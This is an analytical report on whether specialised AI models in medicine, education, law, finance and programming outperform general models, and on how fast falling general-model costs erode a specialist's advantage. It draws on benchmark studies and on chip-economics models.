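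Searching the web and running code also raised the scores of all eleven models that Han and colleagues tested this way. Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, a larger gain than most of the medical fine-tuning produced, though the two measures are not directly comparable. Gemini 4 Argon, which could search but not run code, gained just over one point.

### Education

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general models with two specialised ones: InnoSpark-235B, which was trained for education, and a version of it with extra safety training. One set of tasks covered practical teaching, such as planning a lesson or guiding a pupil through a problem without giving away the answer. The other covered broader judgement, such as how best to support a struggling pupil. Neither specialist came first in either set.

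This is weak evidence against specialising. The practical set has only 45 tasks, although each one calls for a long answer or a whole conversation. On the multiple-choice half of the judgement set, the models tended to choose the same option, which differed from the experts' choice, so their scores were very close. The study also doesn't compare InnoSpark with its base model, so the education training could have helped considerably and still left InnoSpark behind newer general models.

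Jiang and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to teach less well, with a correlation of −0.83 across the nine models. If this holds more widely, a school can't expect one kind of extra training to improve everything it cares about. But nine models is a small sample, and the correlation does not show that safety training caused the weaker teaching.

### What explains the results

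Sorting the studies by opponent removes much of the apparent disagreement.

| The specialist's opponent | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own base model | Warner and colleagues | Medical model ahead in four of five pairs |
| General models of similar or larger size | *Large Language Models in the Clinic* | Medical models ahead at equal size |
| | *BRIDGE* | No general advantage, but MedGemma 27B beat several larger models |
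| Leading general models | *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* | Clinical models ahead in 2023 |
| | Warner and colleagues; *LiveMedBench* | Best general model ahead |
| | Han and colleagues | General models ahead on average |
| | Jiang and colleagues | No specialist in first place |
| Leading general models, against a finished medical product | Vishwanath and colleagues | General models ahead |
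| | Feng and colleagues | OpenEvidence ahead |
| | Zhao and colleagues | Medical systems ahead, in an order that depends on the task |

Field-specific training usually helps, but the choice of base model often makes a larger difference. MedGemma 27B scored 4 points higher than its base model, while Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has no medical specialisation, scored 10 points higher than that same base. *LiveMedBench* attributes the general models' lead mainly to their size. Size matters, but Qwen3-14B also beat MedGemma 27B, which suggests that the quality of general training matters too.

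OpenEvidence's advantage probably comes from which sources it chooses and how it turns them into an answer, rather than from access to medical literature alone. The general models in Feng and colleagues' study could also search the web, and access to literature seems to help the best models little. When *LiveMedBench* gave six models access to medical literature for cases from January 2026, Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, but Baichuan-M3 gained only 0.7 points and GPT-5.2 only 0.3.

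Presentation affects the ratings. When Feng and colleagues showed a separate group of physicians the citations as well as the text, OpenEvidence's margin on ease of checking rose from 26 points to 60. The citations may have revealed which system wrote the answer, so the increase is not a reliable measure of their value. Length also matters, as every system had a positive margin on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter than its rivals' 83% of the time, so some of its poor showing may come from a brief style, which its maker could change without making the model more knowledgeable.

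Baichuan-M4's training data probably explains part of its lead, since the test drew on Chinese guidelines and patients. The advantage seems to require data about the particular task as well as data in Chinese, because Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, a Chinese general model, came second on the explicit questions but seventh on the laboratory reports.

Warner and colleagues expect that further medical training would improve the best general models. Baichuan-M3 partly supports this, since it improved on its strong base model in open-ended tasks but not in checkable ones. Outsiders can't easily run the same test on the leading closed models, because the makers control the weights. Those makers can add medical training to their general models, as OpenAI has done with its physicians' judgements, and any improvement would then count as a gain for general models in the next comparison.

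## Specialising a general model with private data: law, finance and programming

Outsiders can rarely change the weights of a leading closed model freely, so a firm that wants its own specialised model usually starts from an open-weight one. Several firms in law and finance did this in 2026 and published results, though most of the tests were their own or their partners'.

### How a firm trains its own specialist

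Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, introduced Tenet, its first model built on open weights, in August 2026. The *Tenet Research Preview* describes in unusual detail how Harvey specialised a general model for legal work. Harvey started with Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, then assembled about 1,750 practice tasks from public legal data, machine-generated material and the work of hired experts. It used no customer data. Each task has a brief request like one a partner might send a junior lawyer, a folder of client documents, and a checklist of what a good answer must contain. The checklists average about 50 items.

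Harvey trained the model on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task eight times, searching the folder and drafting the document. Another model marked every attempt against the checklist. Training then made the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely, with a small bonus for brevity. For example, if in one of its eight attempts the model found a clause that ends a contract when the company changes owner, it became more likely to look for such clauses. The work took about 150 high-end chips and two months.

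A simpler method is supervised fine-tuning on good worked answers. The firm must already have these answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a reliable way to recognise them. With either method, the firm tests the model on tasks it kept out of training, then runs it on its own or rented machines.

### Supplying documents at run time instead

A firm can also give a general model the relevant documents with each question, without changing the model's weights, an approach called retrieval. The model can then use new documents immediately, and the firm can switch to a better model the day it comes out. A search system can also check whether a lawyer may see a particular client's papers, which is much harder once a model has been trained on them.

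However, the model has to find and read the documents again for every question. Harvey and a partner, Engram, tried to reduce this repeated work using about 100 million tokens of invented client files. They trained a fairly small general model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the files and had it write structured notes about them. Training cut the tokens it used in completed tasks by 58%, and it became competitive with leading general models at a tenth of their cost per query. The trained model still searched the files, but its searches were better targeted.

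CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a commentary from an international law firm, calls retrieval an add-on and argues that changing the weights does more to help a model generalise within a field. The better method probably depends on the kind of knowledge a company has. A model can easily look up a precedent, but an investor's sense of which news stories matter may not be written down anywhere. The company can still train a model on the investor's past choices.

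### Specialists that general models overtook

An early example gives firms some reason to be wary of training their own models. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, from scratch on general text and its own large archive of financial text. Within months, outside researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several of the same financial tests. Because Bloomberg had not built on an existing model, it could not simply move its work to a newer one.

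OpenAI had a similar experience with o1-ioi, which it made by training its general model o1 further on programming and adding a hand-designed procedure for generating many programs and choosing which to submit. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. A later general model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems without the hand-designed procedure, enough for a gold medal. This shows that one step of general progress can improve results more than a good deal of specialised engineering, though not that breadth helped, since o3 was also newer and had more training.

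According to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, Harvey scrapped an earlier custom legal model after general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic beat it on Harvey's own benchmark. Harvey then built its product around those general models, until it returned to training with Tenet.

### Four specialists from 2026

All four new specialists did better than their base models, and three at least matched the best general model in the comparison. Fireworks, which trains and hosts open-weight models, tested a legal model with Harvey before Tenet. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes the model that the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters made for itself. Staff at the hedge fund Bridgewater wrote Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* and trained their model on Thinking Machines' platform.

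| Specialist | Base model | Who ran the test | Specialist's score | Base model's score | Best other general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 (law) | Kimi K2.6 | Fireworks, with Harvey | 15 of 100 tasks | 11 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Harvey Tenet (law) | Kimi K3 | Harvey; Vals AI for the base | 19.7% of tasks | 10.8% | One model ranked above Tenet |
| Thomson-1.0-Large (law) | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson Reuters | 78.4, average of ten legal tests | 73.3 | 78.3 |
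| Bridgewater's model (finance) | Qwen3-235B | Bridgewater | 84.7% accuracy | 44.8% | 78.2% |

The first two rows use Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which has about 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every item on the task's checklist, so a small improvement in its accuracy on individual items can raise its score a lot. If each task has 50 items and errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy per item from 95% to 97% increases the share of tasks it passes from 8% to 22%.

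**A legal model at an eleventh of the cost.** The first row is the source of a widely repeated claim that a specialised legal model matched the frontier at an eleventh of the cost. The claim rests on Fireworks' estimate of inference cost for the 100 tasks, which was $84 with the fine-tuned model and $954 with Claude Opus 4.7. CMS, which got the claim from the Financial Times, mistook this for the cost of training. The saving came almost entirely from the choice of base model, since Kimi K2.6 cost only $75 before fine-tuning. Passing 15 tasks instead of 11 could easily be luck. Opus 4.7 also satisfied more of the individual checklist items, 91.1% against 87.6%, and GLM 5.1, an open-weight general model not fine-tuned for the test, satisfied 89.2% for $121. The result is decent evidence that open-weight models are cheap, but it gives only weak support for specialising them.

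Fireworks got its best score, 18 tasks for $368, by letting GLM 5.1 ask Opus 4.7 for advice.

**Harvey Tenet.** Tenet's gain over its base is larger and more convincing. Fireworks' *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* reports a cost per task of $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for Kimi K3. Because Tenet passed a larger share of tasks, the cost per task passed fell from about $52 to $30. But Harvey tested Tenet itself and took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI, an independent testing company that used slightly different software and marking instructions. Those differences may explain some of the gap.

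On another of Harvey's tests, a set of corporate law tasks written by the data company Mercor, Tenet scored 74.0% and its base model, Kimi K3, scored 58.8%. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in the same software as Tenet, so training accounts for less than half of the difference and software for the rest. Harvey also tested contract negotiation using another company's standard software, and Tenet scored 55.5% to Kimi K3's 49.3%. Tenet did better than its base model on both benchmarks without being trained on either, which suggests that it learned something about legal work in general.

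General models have also improved. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in November, with 27.1%, on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a revised version of the legal test. Tenet is not among the 44 models listed, and scores on the two versions are not comparable. However, Kimi K3 scored only about two points higher on the new version than on the old one, and Tenet would have to score more than seven points higher to match Gemini.

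**Thomson-1.** Thomson Reuters had much more private material. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) lists the legal databases Westlaw and Practical Law, the tax service Checkpoint, Reuters news, and thousands of subject experts on staff. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million. Most of that went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse.

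Chen and colleagues ran every model through the same software with the same prompts. Across 24 tests in law, tax, journalism and general abilities, Thomson averaged 78.5, its base model 73.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 79.5. About a third of Thomson's gain over its base comes from one test of political neutrality, on which the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Political neutrality is valuable to a news publisher but has little to do with legal skill. On the ten legal tests the gain was five points, with the largest improvement on Harvey's agent tasks.

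Elsewhere, the training raised Thomson's score for handling long documents from 53.0 to 75.3, which should help in many fields. But it lowered the model's coding score from 43.9 to 39.9 and its factual accuracy from 76.2 to 73.7, even though Chen and colleagues designed the training to preserve existing abilities. These losses look like mild interference, and they matter little if the model only reviews contracts. Thomson Reuters first used the model for a document-review feature that had previously run on Claude, according to Nolan (2026) in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, and the company still uses several models in the same legal product.

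The hedge fund Bridgewater has a model that sorts documents for investors. Its six tasks include judging whether a news article would interest a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates, and where the boilerplate in an email begins. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with Bridgewater's own investors. The model's error rate was 15.3%, almost 30% lower than the 21.8% of the best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT 5.5. Bridgewater's model also cost about a fourteenth as much to run, because it is smaller.

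To collect the judgements, Bridgewater started with labels from non-experts, many of which were wrong. It trained a model on them, had the model relabel the same documents, and asked its investors to settle only the cases where the model and the original label disagreed. This reduced the amount of expensive expert judgement it needed.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the comparison is not independent and that both companies have an interest in the result. Another fund might disagree with Bridgewater about which articles are interesting, but this hardly matters to Bridgewater, which wants a model that matches its own investors' taste.

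### A coding specialist

Bridgewater (2026) also trained a programming specialist, ReViSQL-K2.6, on top of Kimi K2.6. It translates plain-English questions, such as "How many clients in Ohio placed an order in March?", into SQL, a language for querying databases. In Bridgewater's own test, it got 88.55% right, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, Claude Fable 5 and the best open-weight models fine-tuned for the same task.

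This lead came from more accurate training data, not from secret data. Bridgewater found that errors in the standard training examples had been holding such models back, and it trained on examples that people had checked. A developer of general models could presumably pay for the same checking. The task is also a small part of programming, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a specialist could beat general models at building whole applications.

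### Why private data might give a lasting advantage

Developers of general models can train on nearly all public text, so a specialist model trained only on public text uses little data that they can't also use. Private data is harder to copy, and CMS argues that this may make Bridgewater's lead last longer than those of earlier specialists, which the next generation of general models often overtook.

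Bridgewater's results give this some support. GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 on Bridgewater's tasks and was only slightly more accurate. A more capable model won't automatically classify a small share offering as too minor to interest Bridgewater, though it is clearly financial news. But the comparison covers only the short period between two successive releases from one developer.

By this argument, Tenet's advantage should be easier to copy than Bridgewater's. Harvey used no customer data, and any large AI developer can also hire lawyers to write tasks and checklists. Thomson Reuters is in between, since it owns its databases but other legal publishers have their own material to offer.

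The advantage may not last if general models can learn well enough from context. Given only a plain statement of each of Bridgewater's tasks, general models averaged about 50%, and expert-written instructions raised the best of them to 78.2%. Prompting alone therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap to the trained model. Automatic methods for improving the prompts added nothing, which suggests that the remaining knowledge was hard to put into words. A future general model might infer it by reading thousands of the investors' past decisions, or by remembering their corrections. Bridgewater's data would still be valuable, but the firm would no longer need a specialised model to use it.

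Developers could also buy the data. An investor has a strong reason to refuse, because an insight is worth little in the market once every competitor has it. A publisher might accept a high enough price, because its business is selling information. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed labs will train directly on feedback from their users. This would give them some private data about professional work without buying any, at least where customers allow it.

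The labs can also specialise their own models. On Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, an independent version of the legal test that also penalises invented facts, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 passed 20.8% of the 120 tasks and its general GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15.0%, a difference of about seven tasks. The legal version appears to have its own legal search index, so the gain may not come from training. Still, a law firm may eventually have to choose between two specialists, one of them made by the developer of the leading general model.

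Finally, the experts may not cooperate. CMS asks whether employees will be willing to train a system on skills they spent decades acquiring if they fear it will replace them.

### Specialists start from somebody else's progress

A better base model can improve a specialised model more than specialist training does. Moonshot AI, which makes both Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, reports that K2.6 passed no tasks on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's legal test, while K3 passed 26.7%. Harvey reports that its own training added about nine points to Kimi K3. These gains are only roughly comparable because scores vary a lot between versions of the test. Fireworks, for example, reported that Kimi K2.6 passed 11 tasks in 100. A firm that keeps its training data and methods can reuse them whenever a better base appears. Thomson Reuters changed bases during its project, according to LawNext's *Thomson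 Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026), and its final training run cost only about 1% of the total. Repeating the training on a new base should therefore be much cheaper than the first attempt. In Becker and Murphy's theory, general knowledge helps specialists when they get it too, and firms that can retrain on better bases come close to meeting that condition.

However, they get it late. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a broad index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average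 lag of four months since January 2026.

The delay may be longer on a firm's own work. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models trailing closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. A firm's internal tasks are more like the private ones. Chinese models are the usual bases for these specialists, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* describes how their gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and closed labs make their own models harder to imitate.

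A specialist's own training time adds to the lag. If a firm had started from Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day and taken three months, as Thomson Reuters did with its final base model, it would have launched with general abilities that closed models had reached about five months earlier. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training made up for as much as seven months of general progress, which would cover that delay, but not by much.

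### How the base developer and the specialist share the proceeds

Specialists also depend on somebody continuing to pay for new bases. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model the relationship as a bargain. A base developer and a specialist first agree that the developer will receive a fraction δ of the revenue. The developer then builds a base with performance a₀, and the specialist raises performance to a₁. Revenue equals the final performance. In the simplest version the developer's cost is c₀a₀² and the specialist's is c₁(a₁ − a₀)², so each further improvement costs more than the last. Each side invests until one more unit of performance would cost it as much as its share of the extra revenue, which gives

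a₀ = δ ÷ 2c₀ and a₁ − a₀ = (1 − δ) ÷ 2c₁.

Suppose improving the model costs the developer twice as much as it costs the specialist (c₀ = 2, c₁ = 1), and one unit of revenue or cost is $36 million. These numbers are invented.

| Developer's share | Revenue from the base | Revenue added by the specialist | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9m | $0 | $4.5m | $0 |
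| 67% | $6m | $6m | $6m | $3m |
| 0% | $0 | $18m | $0 | $9m |

A developer that could dictate the terms would still leave a third of the revenue to the specialist, because the specialist would do no work without a share. In this version of the model, that holds only when the specialist can improve the product more cheaply than the developer can. Otherwise the developer would take all the revenue.

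The last row shows that the specialist earns most when the base contributes nothing. This is a weakness of the simple version, which assumes that the cost of the specialist's improvements doesn't depend on the quality of the base. In practice, fine-tuning a useless base would not produce a useful model. Laufer and colleagues also give results for more general costs.

A firm that downloads a free open-weight model pays its maker no share, and in the theoretical model such a maker would invest nothing. Real makers do invest, so they must have other income or motives. Nolan describes early talks in which one maker, Moonshot AI, sought up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from services based on Kimi K3. If makers of open-weight models secure such shares, specialists may have to pay more for their base models, but the makers will have more reason to keep improving them.

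Laufer and colleagues find that when there are many possible specialists, each one either contributes (improves the base model before selling it), free-rides (sells it unchanged) or abstains (stays out of the market). A firm that could already sell the base model at a profit contributes if a little more work would add more to its share of revenue than to its costs, and otherwise free-rides. If the base model is not yet profitable in the firm's field, the firm enters only if some amount of further work would make it profitable.

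A better base model can therefore bring new specialists into a field, or lead existing ones to stop training. Harvey gave up its custom model when general models became good enough to use unchanged, then resumed training when open-weight models became good enough to build on.

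## How fast general progress erodes a specialist's lead

Private data may put a specialist ahead of general models, but how long the lead lasts depends partly on how fast the general models keep improving. Designers of computer chips have faced the same problem for decades. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) works out when a specialised chip is worth its cost.

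### Why general chips won, and why the cycle reversed

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel designed a general chip, the 4004, instead of one that did only what the calculator needed. Software could make the 4004 work as a calculator or as something else, so Intel could also sell it to other customers.

Thompson and Spanuth describe the decades that followed as a cycle. Sales of general chips paid for research and new factories, the improved chips attracted new users, and their purchases paid for the next improvement. By one estimate, processors improved about 400,000-fold between 1971 and 2016. Specialised chips existed throughout, but a buyer who spent millions of dollars on one could expect general chips to overtake it soon.

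General devices don't always replace specialised ones. In the 1910s the Hamilton-Beach Company sold an $11.50 "home motor" that could drive several household appliances, at a time when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. A century later each appliance has its own motor, from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 in a blender. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference mainly to speed of improvement, since motors never became cheap and powerful enough for one design to suit everything. Two cases are not enough to establish this. Weight must matter too, because a blender's motor would be too heavy for a hand-held fan, however cheap it was.

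The cycle for chips began to reverse around 2005, when shrinking transistors stopped making them much faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the performance per dollar of general chips improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. Over ten years, the earlier rate produces a 50-fold improvement and the later one a doubling. Customers responded by keeping their computers for five or six years instead of four.

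Meanwhile, the cost of a leading-edge factory was rising by 11% a year, but the chip market was growing by only 5%. The number of companies with such factories fell from 25 to four in little more than a decade, and Intel stretched the time between generations of chips from two years to three. Slower improvement reduced sales, which left less money for further improvement. Users who moved to specialised chips also stopped funding general-purpose ones, which slowed progress for everyone who stayed.

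Those who stayed often had no good alternative. Databases have plenty of users, but their work arrives unpredictably and much of it has to happen in order. If two people each try to withdraw $100 from an account that holds $125, for example, the bank has to process one request before it can decide on the other. Climate modellers' calculations are better suited to a specialised chip, but there are too few modellers to pay for one.

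### When a specialised chip pays

Suppose a buyer has enough money for one specialised chip. The buyer could spend it instead on a series of general chips, each better than the last, and replace them every m years. Let T be the number of years that the money would last. The specialised chip has performance P_s throughout, so it does P_s × T of work in that time. The general chips start at P_u and improve by a fraction λ each year. Thompson and Spanuth treat this improvement as continuous, at a rate r = ln(1 + λ), so the general chips do

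P_u × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r

of work in total. The specialised chip does at least as much when

P_s ÷ P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT).

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over the period, relative to their starting performance. It rises with both r and T. A specialised chip therefore needs a bigger speed-up when general chips improve faster, or when its own price is higher.

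To find T, Thompson and Spanuth assume that every chip costs κ to manufacture. A general chip also has to cover its share of fixed costs, which they take to be another κ. A specialised chip has to cover κ plus its share of a design cost K, spread over N chips. If sellers add the same percentage markup to both, the price of one specialised chip buys (κ + K ÷ N) ÷ 2κ general ones. Each of those lasts m years, so

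T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + K ÷ (κN)).

Thompson and Spanuth set m at 4 years, κ at $50 and K at $30 million, roughly the cost of a specialised chip made with older manufacturing technology. These are the numbers of chips at which specialising breaks even:

| Speed-up from specialising | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
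| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The formula reproduces these figures. With 167,000 chips, the design cost is $180 per chip, which brings the cost of a specialised chip to $230, compared with $100 for a general one. The same money would therefore buy general chips for 9.2 years. If general chips improve by 48% a year, r is 0.39 and rT is 3.6, so (e^3.6 − 1) ÷ 3.6 is 9.9, close to the assumed speed-up of 10.

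The slowdown helps specialists most when their speed-up is small. It cuts the number of chips needed about twelvefold for a twofold speed-up and about sixfold for a tenfold one.

The same check on the figure of 27,000 chips exposes a weakness in the model. Each specialised chip would cost as much as 11.6 general ones, so T is 46 years, and nobody uses a chip for that long. If a data centre instead replaces all its chips every four years and can run many of them side by side, a chip that is ten times as fast only has to cost less than ten general chips. With the same cost figures, that takes about 32,000 chips, however fast general chips improve. The pace of general progress matters to a specialist mainly when the specialist needs years to recover its costs.

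Rewriting software for a specialised chip adds to those costs. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 per line, converting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. If the whole cost had to be recovered from that one program, a tenfold speed-up at 48% annual improvement would need nearly 3 million chips to pay off. The expense also discourages users from switching back to general chips, because they would have to rewrite the software again.

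### GPUs and custom AI chips

Deep learning created an enormous market for one kind of arithmetic that suits specialised chips. Engineers had designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which involves many similar calculations at once. One GPU that Thompson and Spanuth describe runs at about a third of the speed of an Intel server chip, but it can do 3,584 calculations in parallel, compared with the Intel chip's 28. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, won a leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, down from 25.8% for the previous year's best entry. After that, AI developers bought GPUs in large numbers.

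In 2013 Google estimated that it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It spent 15 months and probably tens of millions of dollars on the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that runs only neural networks. Google did not need outside buyers for the chip because its own services provided enough demand.

GPUs have since become the general option within AI, while custom chips such as the TPU are the specialists. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs, at about 65.5% of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Google at a little over a fifth. These shares are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, compares chips by peak operations per second and does not account for differences in memory or in how well the chips communicate.

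Custom chips have been gaining on GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports projections that shipments of custom chips will grow by 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs, and that custom chips will be in 27.8% of AI servers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the previous quarter.

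This growth can be compatible with Thompson and Spanuth's model, even though improving GPUs make custom chips less attractive, because the volumes are now very large. If a modern TPU cost ten times as much to design as the chip in their example, the break-even number for a tenfold speed-up at 48% annual improvement would rise from 167,000 to 1.67 million, and Broadcom ships that many in a little over six months. A TPU is surely not ten times as good as a GPU of the same age, so this comparison overstates the case for it. On the other hand, the model assumes equal markups, while Google presumably avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Selling TPUs to other companies also spreads the design cost over more chips, and Epoch AI (2026) describes a plan by Broadcom to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

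### How long a cost advantage lasts in AI

General AI models have become cheaper much faster than general chips ever did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach the score at each date, counting all the tokens it used. For example, in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question.

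This estimate gives a rough idea of how long a specialist's cost advantage should last. Suppose a specialised model does a task as well as a general one at a fraction 1/F of the cost, and its own cost then stays the same. After t years the general model costs only F ÷ 13^t times as much as the specialist. The two costs are equal when

t = ln F ÷ ln 13.

An 11-fold advantage, about what Fireworks measured for its legal model over Claude Opus 4.7, would disappear in 0.9 years, and a 200-fold advantage in 2.1 years. These figures depend heavily on the rate of decline, and neither Roodman and Bye nor Thompson and Spanuth calculate them.

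The money saved shrinks even faster than these durations suggest, because most of the saving comes early. Suppose a firm has the same number of tasks every year and would spend B a year on the general model at today's prices. If the general model's cost falls by a factor g each year, the firm's total saving before the specialist loses its advantage is

B × (1 − 1/F − (ln F) ÷ F) ÷ ln g.

| Yearly fall in the general model's cost | An 11-fold advantage lasts | A 200-fold advantage lasts | Total saving from an 11-fold advantage |
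|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.3 years | 7.3 years | 95% of B |
| 4.7-fold | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 45% of B |
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 27% of B |
| 75-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 16% of B |

At 13-fold, even a specialist that cost nothing to run could save only 39% of B in total. A firm with a $1 million annual bill would lose money if it spent more than $390,000 on building one just to save on inference, though better quality or data privacy might still justify the expense.

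Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. They suggest, but have not tested, that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A specialist that does simple work, such as sorting emails, may therefore keep its cost advantage longer than one that competes with the newest abilities of general models.

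A specialist's price lead depends as much on which general model it is compared with as on the trend. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that mid-range general models provide about 90% of the flagships' capability at a sixth of the cost. A specialist that costs one-eleventh as much as a flagship therefore costs more than half as much as a mid-range model. If the mid-range model is good enough for the task, the specialist's remaining price advantage lasts just under three months at the 13-fold rate.

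### Rebuilding the specialist

The calculation assumes that the specialist model does not change, but its owner can retrain it on a newer base model. Suppose each new version starts with an 11-fold cost advantage over the general model. If the owner retrains every six months, the advantage falls to about threefold before each new version restores it. If the owner retrains once a year, the general model becomes slightly cheaper than the specialist just before the new version arrives.

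Specialised AI systems are better placed than chips here, since retraining takes months and needs no new factory. But as general models get cheaper, a firm has less to save by retraining its own. A firm that would have spent $5 million a year on general models at last year's prices would now spend about $385,000 a year for the same work. Thomson Reuters' final training run cost up to $450,000, and a firm spending $385,000 a year could not recover $450,000 within a year even if its new specialised model cost nothing to run.

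This changes if the firm uses more AI as prices fall. Tom's Hardware reports that total token use rose more than 25-fold in a year. If a firm runs 13 times as many tasks each year while the price per task falls 13-fold, its bill stays the same, and rebuilding remains as worthwhile as before. Specialists should therefore last longer in firms whose use of AI is growing quickly.

Cheaper hardware also lowers the cost of running an existing specialist, but this extends its lead only slightly. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an account of Epoch AI's full study, puts the historical fall in the cost of computing at 1.51-fold a year. If the specialist's cost fell at that rate, an 11-fold advantage would last 1.1 years instead of 0.9. The difference is small because most of the fall in general models' costs comes from better models, not cheaper hardware.

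### Which rate applies to a real buyer?

Other estimates of the rate of decline differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, while CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the factor at about thirty.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline, using more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving each year. This is the 2.1-fold rate in the table. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because token use by models that reason at length grew faster than the price per token fell.

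These results conflict less than they seem to. Roodman and Bye measure the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, which assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu covers the prices of the many models on sale, including ones that a careful buyer would have abandoned. As Pplware notes, real customers don't keep switching, so they don't get the full saving. A buyer who is seriously considering a specialist has presumably compared the alternatives, so the faster rates are probably closer to what that buyer would see. A firm that always uses the newest flagship may see no fall in its bill, although it gets better work for the money.

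Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on which tests are included. Leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the estimate. Roodman and Bye's rate could be wrong for a similar reason, because developers may train their models specifically for well-known tests.

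Even an accurate average could mislead for a particular task. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics, but only 7- to 10-fold on games such as chess puzzles. *The Price of Progress* cites an earlier study that found declines of 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on another. An 11-fold advantage would last nine months at the faster of these two rates and two years at the slower. The two sets of problems are also far more similar to each other than either is to a task such as sorting a hospital's referrals.

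For some work, no general model is good enough at any price. Bridgewater's own model was more accurate than every general model in its comparison, so lower prices alone could not yet make any of them an adequate replacement. In such cases, the specialist's lead depends on how soon general models learn to do the task, and price matters only after that.

### Waiting or specialising

Thompson and Spanuth's cycle could also operate in AI. Sales of general models help fund the next ones. A specialist built on a closed model still brings money to that model's developer, but one built on a free open-weight model takes a customer away from the developers who sell general models. If enough customers leave, general models might improve more slowly, which would make specialising more attractive to the remaining customers. Rapid price falls could also weaken the cycle, because developers have little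 time to profit from each new ability. So far this is only a possibility, and whether general progress is slowing is a separate question.

Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would adopt an AI service now if a better and cheaper one is only months away. A firm deciding whether to specialise can avoid this problem by using a general model today and postponing only the specialist. It loses whatever the specialist would have saved in the meantime, but it can start later from a better base.

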